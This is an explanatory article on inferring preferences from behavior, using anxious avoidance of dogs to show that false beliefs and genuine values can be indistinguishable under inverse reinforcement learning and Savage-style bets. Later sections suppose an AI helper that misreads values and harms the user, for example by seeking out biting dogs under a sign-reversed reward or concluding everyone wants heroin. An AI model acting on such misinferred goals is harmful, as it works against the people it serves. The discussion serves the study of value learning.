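# Telling distorted beliefs from real values when inferring preferences from anxious behavior

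## What does it mean to ask whether a fear is a belief or a value?

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do, choose or say. Choices often reflect preferences fairly directly. People who keep buying tea, for example, probably like it. Anxious behavior is harder to interpret. People who avoid dogs, flights or parties may overestimate the likely harm, mind the harm more than others do, or want to avoid feeling afraid. An exaggerated expectation of harm is a mistake that better information could correct, but a strong dislike of being bitten or frightened may not be a mistake.

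Suppose someone crosses the street to avoid every dog, though crossing takes a little time and trouble. The walker may think dogs bite passers-by far more often than they do. Or the walker may have a fair idea of the odds but mind a bite much more than other people would, as a concert pianist might mind a bite to the hand. The walker may instead care little about the bite and cross to avoid the pounding heart and minute of dread that come with passing a dog. Or the walker may cross automatically, before weighing anything, in a reaction that depends on neither the odds nor the walker's wishes. Real people may well combine several of these.

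The dread explanation is easy to overlook but may be common. Elsey and Kindt (2021), in *Expectations of objective threats and aversive feelings in specific fears*, asked people afraid of spiders, needles or snakes which would be worse in an encounter, the danger or the way it would make them feel. In each of five online samples, between 75 and 95 percent of the fearful participants chose the feeling. None of the samples concerned dogs, and people's answers in an online survey may not reflect what drives their behavior when the animal is in front of them. Still, Elsey and Kindt point out that expecting to feel terrible is usually more realistic than expecting an attack, because fearful people do feel terrible.

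### Caution, anxiety and phobia

Researchers commonly use "fear" for the response to a close, immediate threat and "anxiety" for the response to a distant or uncertain one. Both prompt defensive behavior, including avoidance, which means keeping away from the threat or leaving when it appears. Yamamori and Robinson (2023), in *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*, stress that these responses are adaptive in moderation. Animals need to avoid threats to survive, but these responses become a problem when they are excessive or occur in the wrong situations.

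WHO's *Anxiety disorders* (2025) distinguishes anxiety disorders from ordinary anxiety by their intensity, persistence and interference with daily life, and estimates that 359 million people had one in 2021. Phobias are anxiety disorders. The US National Institute of Mental Health's *Phobias and Phobia-Related Disorders* defines a phobia as an intense fear of, or aversion to, a specific object or situation, out of proportion to the actual danger, and includes dogs among its examples. *The efficacy of augmented reality exposure therapy* cites data from 22 countries showing that 7.4 percent of people had a specific phobia at some point in their lives.

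A diagnosis of specific phobia doesn't settle whether the walker has a false belief. Under DSM-5, the current edition of the American diagnostic manual, the fear must be out of proportion to the danger and cause significant distress or impairment, and it typically lasts six months or more. The previous edition also required that the person recognize the fear as excessive. SAMHSA's *DSM-IV to DSM-5 Specific Phobia Comparison* (2016), a US government table comparing the two editions, shows that DSM-5 dropped this requirement. The diagnosis now covers both people who are convinced that the dog will attack and people who know it won't, and only the first group has a false belief about the danger.

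"Actual danger" also depends on where the walker lives. Rabies kills an estimated 59,000 people a year, and dog bites account for up to 99 percent of those deaths, according to the review *Are children and dogs best friends?*. The victims are mostly in poor communities with little access to vaccine. Keeping well away from every stray is sensible there. Under ICD-11, the World Health Organization's manual, clinicians are to judge a fear against the real risk, taking into account cultural norms and the person's usual surroundings (Domschke and Zwanzger, 2025, *Taxonomy of anxiety disorders*).

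In practice, phobia is distinguished from caution largely by the requirement that it cause distress or impairment, which interviewers apply unevenly. *Harmonized psychiatric diagnosis data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study*, which draws on a large American study of children, shows that counting specific phobia among the anxiety disorders raises their combined prevalence from 2.3 to 10.2 percent. A likely reason is that the interview did not strictly separate phobias from ordinary childhood fears. A walker who pays one unit per dog and gives it no further thought probably has no disorder, but we can still ask whether the fear is a belief or a value.

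### Weighing odds against costs

Expected utility is the standard tool for stating the question precisely. It multiplies how good or bad each possible outcome would be by its probability and adds up the results. For a single feared harm, this is threat probability times threat cost. If the walker believes that a passing dog bites with probability *p*, and a bite would cost *c* units, then walking on has an expected cost of *p* × *c*. Crossing costs 1 unit, so a walker who weighs things this way crosses whenever *p* × *c* is greater than 1. If being afraid is itself unpleasant, that adds a cost whether or not the dog bites.

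Invented numbers make the explanations easier to compare. Suppose that dogs on this street actually bite one passer-by in 10,000, and that most people would rate the badness of a bite at 1,000 units.

| Walker | Believed chance of a bite | Cost of a bite | Cost of fear itself | Expected cost of walking on | What the walker does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1 | Walks on |
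| Overrates the danger | 1 in 500 | 1,000 | 0 | 2 | Crosses |
| Minds bites more | 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 2 | Crosses |
| Dislikes being afraid | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.9 | 2 | Crosses |
| Reacts automatically | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1 | Crosses anyway |

Crossing the street is a single decision, but most behavior is a series of decisions, each of which changes what is possible next. Economists and computer scientists model such a series as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) lists its parts. An MDP has states (a dog ahead, the far pavement, bitten, safely home) and actions (walk on, cross). Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each of the others. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state for how much the person values it. A discount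 factor sets how much later rewards count compared with present ones. The worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the states it is likely to lead to, and the best plan picks the action with the highest worth in every state.

A person acts on the transition probabilities they believe in, which may differ from the real ones. The person who avoids dogs may overestimate the chance of being bitten, which is a distortion in their transition beliefs, or may have an unusual dislike of bites or of fear, which is part of their reward function.

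The automatic reaction is neither a belief nor a reward. Yamamori and Robinson describe a common model in which two quantities drive behavior. One is the learned value of each action, such as −1 for crossing here. The other is the value of the situation as a whole, which turns negative when the situation predicts something bad and then pushes the person toward avoidance, even if avoidance would achieve little. A separate parameter sets the strength of this push. In the table, the typical walker prefers walking on by 0.9 units, so any push above 0.9 makes that walker cross the street, even though beliefs and rewards haven't changed. Such reactions are quick and often useful, but they cause mistakes when the situation calls for the opposite response. Yamamori and Robinson report that people with clinical levels of anxiety have more trouble overriding them.

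### From behavior back to wants

An MDP normally takes beliefs and rewards and produces behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works in reverse, starting from observed behavior and looking for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000, partly to model human and animal learning and partly to give machines a goal that nobody had managed to write down. Economists had already been doing something very similar for years, under the name dynamic discrete choice. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips. Such a system would detect when someone keeps taking a longer route.

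To run the calculation backward, the observer has to assume something about how people get from rewards to actions, usually that they choose almost optimally, with some random slips. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) write the standard version of this assumption by making the probability of an action proportional to *e*^(α × expected utility). When α is zero, the person acts at random, and as α grows, the person picks the best action more reliably. With α at 3, the walker who overrates bites crosses about 95 percent of the time and the typical walker about 6 percent.

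This assumption often comes with a second one, that people's beliefs match the facts. Economists call it rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong assumption that researchers make to get a definite answer. Suppose an observer who makes it sees the dog-avoider cross ten times out of ten. A typical walker would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing that by accident, so slips can't explain it. The observer also assumes that the walker knows the true chance of a bite, which is 1 in 10,000. If the reward function includes only bites and detours, the observer can explain the crossings only by raising the penalty for a bite above 10,000 units, the point at which crossing makes sense. The observer therefore concludes that the walker minds bites more than ten times as much as everyone else does, even if the walker minds them exactly as much and is only wrong about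 the odds.

Evans and colleagues give two everyday examples of the same error. A smoker lights up every day while wishing to quit, so a model that predicts the next cigarette very well may still be wrong about what the smoker values. In the second example, a person sets out toward a noodle shop that is closed, and an observer who assumes the person knows this has to find some other reason for the route. To avoid the error, Evans and colleagues infer beliefs, preferences and planning flaws together. This often produces several explanations, each with a probability, where the standard method would produce one.

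Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call the near-optimality assumption a big limitation, and a more pressing one as AI assistants become more personal and have to infer what people want in tasks those people have not yet mastered. Researchers have built methods that relax this assumption, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) counts false beliefs among the flaws such methods can now allow for.

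But relaxing one part of the assumption can leave the rest in place. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 52 people who steered a pedestrian across a simulated road. Standard IRL assumes that people plan all the way to the end. When the researchers let foresight be short and vary with the situation, the model's top prediction matched the participant's actual move 65 percent of the time, up from 55 percent. But both versions of the model learned to cross in the simulator's actual traffic, so they would still treat a participant who overestimated the chance of being hit as having judged it correctly. Foresight also varied less in more anxious participants, but the correlation was weak (−0.30), and it shrank to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled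 for task performance.

### Two working definitions

A belief is miscalibrated when the probability a person assigns to an event differs systematically from how often the event happens. A single bite does not show that an estimate of 1 in 10,000 was wrong, but ten years without one would count against an estimate of 1 in 2.

As a working definition, a genuine value is an evaluation the person would keep if all their relevant beliefs were accurate. The definition is disputable, but it gives a usable test. If each walker in the table learned the true frequency of bites and fully accepted it, the one who overrated the danger would face an expected cost of 0.1 and stop crossing. The pianist would keep crossing, as would the walker who dislikes being afraid, if the fear persisted. The automatic reaction might also continue despite the new information.

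The test also shows that a mistaken belief can affect how bad someone thinks an outcome would be, not only how likely they think it is. Suppose someone puts the harm of a dog bite at 20,000 units because they are convinced that any bite means rabies, but dogs in their country don't carry it. Their estimate would fall if they knew the facts, so it counts as a miscalibrated belief about what follows a bite, even though it looks like an unusual dislike of bites.

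A helper that mistakes the walker's overestimate of the danger for a value will do the walker more harm than good. Suppose the walker meets one dog a day. At the true rate of one bite per 10,000 dogs, the walker would be bitten about once in 27 years. Over that time, the helper will plan dog-free routes whose detours burden the walker by 10,000 units in total, all to prevent one bite that the walker would rate at 1,000. The walker will also lose chances to learn how rarely dogs bite.

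A helper can also make the opposite error, mistaking the pianist's caution for a delusion and continuing to choose the direct route. Over the same 27 years, it avoids 10,000 units of detours but leads to a bite that counts for 20,000 units, against the wishes of someone who judged the odds correctly from the start. The harm comes sooner for the walker who dislikes being afraid, because that walker feels 1.9 units of dread at every dog, including those that do nothing.

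## Why can the same avoidance be explained by either?

Choices depend on both beliefs and values, and someone who sees only the choices often cannot tell how much each contributed. Suppose a small loose dog lives beside a path that several people use. Dogs like it bite one passer-by in 1,000, and most people would mind a bite 20 times as much as the detour around the field. If the detour is a loss of 1 unit, a bite is a loss of 20. A person with accurate beliefs and ordinary dislikes expects to lose 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 units by walking past the dog, which is less than the 1 unit lost on the detour, so they stay on the path. Three other people take the detour.

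| Person | Believed chance of a bite | Cost of a bite | Cost of fear itself | Expected cost of walking past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, with ordinary costs | 0.001 | 20 | 0 | 0.02 |
| A, who overrates the danger | 0.1 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| B, who minds bites more | 0.001 | 2,000 | 0 | 2 |
| C, who dislikes being afraid | 0.001 | 20 | 2 | 2.02 |

A, B and C would all accept a detour of about 2 units. An observer could establish this by watching them on days when the detour is longer or shorter, since they all take it at 1.9 units and all walk past the dog at 2.1. C would accept a very slightly longer detour than the others, but that difference would disappear if C's fear counted for 1.98 units. Thousands more observations would make the figure of 2 more precise, but they would not show how it divides into the probability of a bite and how bad a bite would be. A believed chance of 0.5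 and a bite as bad as 4 units would fit equally well, as would 0.02 and 100 units.

Explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict exactly the same behavior in the data at hand. They are identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of it would single out one of them. Even unlimited data on detours would not distinguish the explanations here. Occasional slips don't help either, because in the standard model of noisy choice the rate of slips depends on expected costs, which are the same for A and B.

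### Reading the dog

People seldom decide on general odds alone. They also look at whether the dog is growling or wagging its tail, though neither sign is fully reliable. Signal detection theory deals with decisions based on such uncertain signs. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, illustrate it with a scowl, which can mean anger or just concentration. Someone who treats every scowl as a threat will catch the angry people but raise many false alarms, while someone who ignores scowls will avoid the false alarms but miss the real threats. With dogs, a false alarm means taking a detour around a harmless one, and a miss means walking past one that bites.

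Because biting and harmless dogs can look alike, a person has to decide how much evidence of danger is enough. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, propose using the theory to study anxiety and mood disorders, and they give the standard formula for the best threshold. For the dog it comes to this:

β = (odds that the dog is harmless) × (what a detour wastes if it is harmless) ÷ (what a detour saves if it would bite)

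The best policy is to take the detour whenever the evidence is more than β times as likely to come from a biting dog as from a harmless one. For the calibrated person, the odds that the dog is harmless are 999 to 1. A needless detour wastes 1 unit, and a useful one saves 19, which is the 20 units lost to a bite minus the 1 unit lost to the detour. β is therefore 999 ÷ 19, or about 53, so this person walks past unless the dog looks very threatening. For A, who thinks one such dog in ten bites, β is 9 ÷ 19, or 0.47. For B, who has the odds right but has 1,999 units to save, it is 999 ÷ 1,999, or 0.50. Both figures are below 1, so A and B take the detour even when the dog gives no sign either way.

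Doubling the believed odds of danger halves β, and so does doubling how much worse a miss is than a detour. Researchers usually put the threshold on a scale of how threatening the dog looks. Either change moves it in the same direction on that scale, by the natural logarithm of 2 divided by d′, a measure of how different biting and harmless dogs look. An observer therefore can't tell from the threshold which of the two has changed. A and B differ slightly, at 0.47 and 0.50, and an observer with enough data could detect that. But the difference disappears if B rates a bite at 2,110 units instead of 2,000, and nobody knows B's rating in advance.

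C loses 2 units to fear when passing any dog but only 1 by taking the detour, so C will go around even an obviously friendly dog, while A and B would walk past if the dog looked friendly enough. This difference would help distinguish C from A and B if C's fear stayed the same whatever the dog looked like. But if the fear rises and falls with the apparent chance of a bite, it has exactly the same effect as an extra penalty for being bitten, and C becomes indistinguishable from B.

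An experiment that Locke and Robinson reanalyzed shows the problem in real data. Aylward, Hales and colleagues asked people to say whether a tone was high or low, and paid four times as much for correctly naming the high tone as for the low one. To earn the most, people should lean toward "high" when unsure. On Locke and Robinson's scale, where zero means no lean and negative numbers mean a lean toward "high", the best threshold was −0.4. The control group averaged −0.13. A group with clinically significant anxiety or low mood averaged 0.05, a slight lean toward the answer that paid less.

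The formula can convert the 0.05 back into either a belief or a value. If people in that group valued the money as the payment scheme did, they behaved as though 83 percent of the tones were low, when the true share was half. If they judged the frequencies correctly, they behaved as though the larger reward was worth about 16 percent less to them than the smaller one. Either reading reproduces the group's average threshold exactly. Other explanations are also possible, since healthy people commonly lean less than they should in such tasks, as the control group did.

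### Why bets don't settle it

If the trouble is that a bite is unpleasant, an observer could try to measure the walker's belief with money instead. The observer could offer a ticket that pays a small prize if the dog bites the next passer-by, and see how much the walker will pay for it. Decision theorists have tried to measure beliefs this way for about a century, and Leonard Savage gave the method its best-known form in 1954.

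*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) explains Savage's approach to inferring beliefs from choices. Savage described the world as a set of possible states, one of which is true. An act, such as buying a ticket, leads to a particular consequence in each state. He listed several postulates about a person's preferences among acts. One requires that someone who would rather bet on rain than on snow for a small prize should also prefer rain for a large prize. If the preferences satisfy all the postulates, they fit a person who maximizes expected utility, and Savage's theorem gives a single set of probabilities, which appear to be that person's beliefs.

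But the probabilities are unique only if a given consequence is worth the same in every state. *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987, sketches a case where it isn't. In Baccelli's version, Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Smith, a surgeon, thinks the chances are even. But if his wife dies, he will enjoy everything less, and any sum of money will be worth half as much to him.

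Suppose Smith can choose between 50 dollars if his wife's operation succeeds and 100 dollars if it fails. He thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, but he is indifferent between the offers because he expects to get only half the usual pleasure from money if the operation fails. An observer who assumes he values a dollar equally in both cases will conclude that he gives success a two in three chance. If her death would make money worthless to him, the same observer would conclude that he thinks she can't die.

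The observer could not detect the mistake from Smith's bets, because a simple halving of utility leaves his choices consistent with all of Savage's postulates. Some other changes in utility would be detectable. For example, if Smith would become more cautious with money after his wife's death, his bets would imply different odds for small stakes than for large ones, and the observer would see that something was wrong.

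The economist Edi Karni has pointed out that the problem is general. Suppose some set of probabilities and utilities fits a person's choices. If we multiply the probability of one state by any positive number, divide the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, the new set fits the choices just as well. In the dog example, a factor of 111 turns the version of B who rates a bite at 2,110 units into A. It raises the believed chance of a bite from 1 in 1,000 to exactly 1 in 10 and cuts what the detour saves in the biting state from 2,109 units to 19.

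Baccelli concludes that choices alone support very little about a person's beliefs. If someone cares what happens if a certain event occurs, they must give that event some probability above zero. We can't infer anything firmer from their choices, even that they think one event more likely than another.

Baccelli argues that Savage's method cannot be defended on the ground that constant utility is the simpler assumption. Simplicity is a good reason to accept an approximation that the data show to be slightly off, but here both assumptions fit the same choices, so the data cannot distinguish them. Utility could plausibly vary with circumstances, too. Insurance economists routinely assume that money is worth different amounts to people in good and bad health. A walker with a bitten hand may need money more than usual, to pay a doctor, or may be too shaken to care about a prize. In either case,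 the price of the ticket would depend on how much the walker values money after a bite, as well as on the walker's belief about the dog.

### Watching a series of choices

A longer record of someone's daily walks doesn't settle the question, because treating the walks as a series of connected decisions, as a Markov decision process does, also adds unknowns. The smallest interesting case has two states (a dog ahead, or a clear pavement) and two actions (keep on, or cross the street). The observer needs to know the reward for each action in each state, which makes four numbers. For each of those four combinations, the walker also has a belief about the chance of meeting a dog on the next block, which makes four more. The discount factor brings the total to nine. The record provides only two numbers, which are how often the walker crosses when there is a dog ahead and how often when there isn't.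 More days of watching make those two numbers more accurate but don't add any others.

Even if the observer knew the walker's beliefs and discount factor exactly, four rewards would remain to be found from two frequencies. Suppose that all the dogs keep to one side of the street, so that crossing always takes the walker from the dog side to the clear side or back. Later blocks count 0.9 times as much as the present one. These two walkers then behave identically:

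| State and action | Reward for a walker who dislikes dogs | Reward for a walker who likes crossing away from dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Dog ahead, keep on | −2 | 0 |
| Dog ahead, cross | −3 | 17 |
| Clear, keep on | 0 | 0 |
| Clear, cross | −1 | −19 |

The walker who dislikes dogs loses 2 units on every block with a dog and 1 unit for every crossing. The other walker doesn't mind dogs, but loves crossing away from one and hates crossing toward one. When there is a dog ahead, crossing is better than staying by 1.7 units for both walkers, counting later blocks. When their side is clear, staying is better by 3.7 units. The two walkers therefore make the same choices, and under the standard model of noise they make mistakes equally often.

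The rewards in the right-hand column come from those on the left by a method that computer scientists call reward shaping. At each step, it adds a bonus for the walker's current state, here 20 units for having a dog ahead, and subtracts the discounted value of the bonus expected in the next state. In symbols, the new reward is the old reward plus Φ(current state) minus the discount factor times the expected Φ(next state), where Φ is the bonus. Over a whole walk, each bonus cancels the amount subtracted at the step before, leaving only the bonus for the starting point, which no choice can affect.

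The difference matters when the street changes, for example if the dogs start following people across. The walker who dislikes dogs now has a dog nearby either way and loses 3 units by crossing but only 2 by keeping on, so this walker stops crossing. The walker who likes crossing away from dogs can now gain 17 units on every block, and so crosses every time. A helper that had learned the wrong column would have predicted the walker's habits perfectly for years, but would now give bad advice. Rawat and Rust point out more generally that rewards that fit the same behavior can imply different behavior once the transition probabilities change.

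They also give an extreme example of the problem. Set the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. A walker who crosses nine times out of ten when there is a dog ahead gets −0.11 for crossing and −2.30 for keeping on. If later rewards are left out, the usual noisy-choice formula converts these numbers back into a nine-in-ten chance of crossing. Including later rewards changes nothing, because in the model that Rawat and Rust use, every state then has a total value of exactly zero, so it doesn't matter where an action leads. A reward built this way fits any behavior perfectly, but it doesn't represent bites, dread or detours, and it predicts that the walker will go on crossing nine times out of ten even after the dogs start to follow.

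When the observer does know the beliefs and the discount factor, reward shaping is the only ambiguity left. Two rewards then produce the same behavior if and only if some choice of Φ turns one into the other. Kang (2026) states this result in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, and Magnac and Thesmar proved it for economists' models in 2002. In the street example, Φ has one free value for each of the two states, which accounts for the gap between four rewards and two frequencies.

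An observer of anxious behavior usually doesn't know the person's beliefs. Each possible set of beliefs has its own family of matching rewards, which always includes the logarithm reward. The observer can therefore attribute any belief about dogs to the walker, however strange, and find a reward that makes the walker's behavior reasonable given that belief. Economists often rule out some of these rewards by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state. Rawat and Rust call that assumption far from innocuous, because a model can fit the behavior perfectly even when the assumption is wrong.

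### When the planning may be faulty too

So far the walkers have all acted sensibly on whatever they believed and wanted, apart from random slips. Real people also forget, plan badly and react automatically. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can learn about people's wants without assuming anything about how well people pursue them.

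Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function and a planner. The planner is everything that turns the person's wants into behavior, including reasoning, biases and false beliefs. A's exaggerated fear of bites therefore belongs to the planner, and B's strong dislike of bites belongs to the reward function. Together, the two parts produce a policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. To give the observer the best chance, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy and could learn nothing more by watching. The observer must then split the policy back into a planner and a reward function.

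Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The one-line proof pairs an arbitrary reward function with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs the policy. The pair fits the behavior perfectly, so the behavior can't rule that reward function out. They also cite Everitt and colleagues, who showed that whatever an AI system does when it knows nothing about the right reward function, some reward function would make its behavior at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

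Theorems of this type are common in machine learning, and researchers usually escape them by preferring simple explanations to complicated ones. A planner that contains a ready-made list of everything a person will ever do looks like the kind of explanation that Occam's razor should remove. The main claim of the paper is that it doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward function. They then describe three absurd pairs that are all very short by this measure. Applied to someone who avoids dogs, the pairs look like this:

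| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy whatever the rewards are | Zero for everything | The walker wants nothing and avoids dogs anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy prescribes, 0 for anything else | The walker wants each detour for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy prescribes, 0 for anything else | The walker hates each detour and always does the most hateful thing available |

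If a planner and reward function fit the behavior, running the planner on the reward function generates the policy. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each of the three absurd pairs consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so it can't be much longer than that description. All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation of this person can be.

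A fourth pair may be more worrying because it is built from the true planner and the true reward function. The sign of every reward is reversed, and the planner reverses the signs again before using them. The behavior stays the same, and the program is barely longer. But under this explanation, the walker who wanted to avoid bites now wants to be bitten and consistently acts against that desire, so an AI system that accepted it and tried to help would look for dogs that bite.

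These results hold for any programming language in which the few operations involved are short to write. The paper then conjectures that a sensible explanation, which people would recognize as a fair account of someone's wants and failings, is much longer than the absurd ones. The main reason given is that a sensible explanation has to specify which behavior is a mistake and by how much, and the policy doesn't contain that information. In one experiment, people offered different prices for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of their wants would have to include how much this distorted each offer and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

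The conjecture can be challenged. A full account of someone's wants and biases would be long, but so would a full account of their behavior, and the shortest way to describe the behavior might be to describe the wants and biases that cause it. The sensible explanation would then be the simplest, but only by a few lines of code, since the absurd pairs could reuse its description of the policy. The reversed pair would be nearly as short whether or not the conjecture is true.

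Adding common sense to Occam's razor can rule out the explanation that people who avoid dogs want to be bitten, but it can't decide between A and B, because both are sensible. One changes the chance of a bite from 0.001 to 0.1, and the other changes how bad a bite is from 20 to 2,000, so each changes a single number by a factor of 100. It is hard to see how any reasonable measure of simplicity could rank one above the other.

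Another of the absurd pairs also resembles something real. Its planner, which follows the policy whatever the rewards are, is a ridiculous account of a whole person but a fair description of a reflex. Someone who flinches from a dog before thinking about it is momentarily acting without regard to rewards. An observer who ruled out such planners altogether would have to explain every flinch as the result of a belief or a desire.

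### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as a mistake. The observer cannot get these from behavior alone. They compare this to David Hume's argument that what ought to be cannot be derived from what is. For example, the observer might assume that people don't want to be bitten, or that a person's dislike of bites stays the same when the person reads a table of bite statistics.

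Suppose that A reads the table and starts walking past the dog. An observer would naturally conclude that A had been wrong about the danger. But a policy covers every situation, including what A does after reading statistics, so the theorem applies to this behavior too. Some planner and reward function fit the story that A always knew the odds, and that reading the table made A stop caring about bites. To rule this out, the observer has to assume that statistics change beliefs and leave values alone. That assumption is small and very plausible, but it doesn't come from A's behavior.

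No observation can change the relative probability of two explanations that predict exactly the same things. In physics, this does no harm. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by one of the paper's authors, describes an imaginary theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory and get the same bridge. But when two explanations of a person's behavior differ about their preferences, an AI system that acts on the wrong one may do something very different from what the person wants.

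A reader's comment under the post gives an example close to anxious avoidance. Suppose an AI system learns that people sometimes act against their own wishes, as when someone drinks coffee every morning but would rather not need it. The system might then notice that people who try heroin like it and want more, and could conclude that everybody wants heroin and that those who avoid it are making a mistake. Avoiding heroin would then look just like a phobia, a groundless reluctance that keeps people from something they would enjoy. Most of us would say that the reluctance is wise and the craving is the problem, but that judgment is a normative assumption, and the record of who takes heroin is the same either way.

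### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about behavior, and an observer may have other evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only if he holds two particular cards. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and trust the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, taking his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. The two explanations give her opposite desires and opposite beliefs about who will win, but she calls under either one.

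If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether it calculates the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner. This would help only if the program's variables meant what their names suggest, and a human brain has no named variables. Still, the example shows that evidence from inside a person could distinguish between explanations that fit the same behavior.

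The theorem also allows some explanations to be more believable than others. It shows that data and a preference for simplicity are not enough to choose between them, but not how much more is needed. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions about planners and rewards, together with enough data, would allow an observer to work out the rest. Behavior is no harder to predict under the theorem, since all the competing explanations predict it equally well. The result about doing half as badly as possible is a worst case across every conceivable reward function, including many that no human has ever had, so it does not estimate how wrong a real system would be about a real person. A system that assumes the wrong kind of planner can still do damage.

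The most obvious objection is that people infer the reasons for each other's behavior all the time. When a friend crosses the street to avoid a dog, we decide, often without thinking, that the friend is frightened, was once bitten, or wants to keep new trousers clean. Different observers often agree. If the theorem were a serious obstacle, it seems that nobody could understand anybody else.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. If people agree about each other's motives, they must be relying on shared assumptions that they did not get from watching behavior. On this view, everyday success at reading other people is consistent with the theorem and suggests that most people already have the missing assumptions. But the ability may be very hard to program into a machine, like other social skills that feel easy to people.

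Shared assumptions can also be wrong, and not everyone holds them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. Anxiety may be especially easy to misread because many observers have never strongly feared the thing in question. They may assume that a person who runs from a spider thinks it is dangerous. Yet in Elsey and Kindt's surveys, most people with such fears said that the feeling would be worse than the danger. Several observers could therefore agree that someone has a false belief about spiders and all be wrong.

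## What data or assumptions can separate them?

An observer who can change the situation can often tell the explanations apart. A, B and C all take a detour of 1 unit around the dog beside the path. A thinks the chance of a bite is one in ten instead of one in 1,000, B minds a bite 100 times as much as most people, and C loses 2 units to fear near any dog.

Suppose the observer makes one change on each of three days. On the first, each person reads accurate bite statistics and believes them. On the second, the dog wears a muzzle that everyone trusts. On the third, each person wears padding that makes any bite a tenth as bad. The table shows how much each person expects to lose by walking past the dog on each day. Anyone who expects to lose more than 1 unit takes the detour.

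| Person | No change | Accurate statistics | Muzzle | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, who overrates the danger | 2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, who minds bites more | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C, who dislikes being afraid | 2.02 | 2.02 | 2 | 2.002 |

Only A stops taking the detour after reading the statistics. With the muzzle, both A and B stop taking it, while C continues. The padding also makes A and B stop, but it leaves them with exactly the same expected loss, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

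The padding changes only one quantity, but it doesn't separate A from B. It divides the harm of a bite by ten for both people, so their expected losses, which were equal before, stay equal. If the observer could somehow set the harm of a bite to exactly 20 units for everyone, A would keep taking the detour and B would stop. So a useful test has to change one quantity to a value the observer knows and leave the others fixed.

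The observer can learn more by varying the length of the detour to find the longest one a person will accept. That length is *p* × *c* + *f*, where *p* is the believed chance of a bite, *c* is how much the person dislikes being bitten and *f* is how much they dislike the fear. With the muzzle on, *p* is zero, so the longest acceptable detour equals *f*. After the person sees the statistics, *p* is 0.001, so the new longest detour gives *c*. The longest detour the person accepted at the start then gives the original *p*. For A, the three measurements are 0, 0.02 and 2 units, so *f* is 0, *c* is 20 and *p* was 0.1. For B they are 0, 2 and 2, and for C they are 2, 2.02 and 2.02.

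Real interventions give less clear results. A muzzle could frighten C more by suggesting that the dog has bitten someone. Reassuring statistics may calm C, who would then walk past and look like A. A may not believe the statistics, keep taking the detour and look like B. Someone who avoids dogs automatically could ignore all three changes and look like C. The observer still has to assume that statistics change beliefs but not values.

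### Assuming that one side is known

Observers who cannot intervene usually assume that they know either the person's beliefs or the person's values. Under rational expectations, they assume the person believes the true odds. A accepts detours of up to 2 units, so they divide 2 by the true probability of 0.001, infer that A values avoiding the harm at 2,000 units, and mistake A for B.

The assumption does less harm when the false belief has little effect on behavior. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) describes simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go astray. The learning algorithm treated them as well-informed planners who made random slips. The error in the inferred reward was small when the false belief barely changed their behavior, and it tended to grow as the behavior changed more. A belief that makes someone always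 take the detour, when they otherwise never would, changes behavior a great deal, so the error may be large.

Observers can also fix the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. The researchers reasonably assumed that a server wants to win the game, so they set the reward at 1 for winning it and 0 for losing. Where a player serves at each score then shows how the player thinks serve direction affects the chance of winning. Knowing the reward was not enough, so the researchers also had to restrict the form that the beliefs could take. In the two-state street example, an observer who knew every reward would still have to infer four beliefs from two frequencies.

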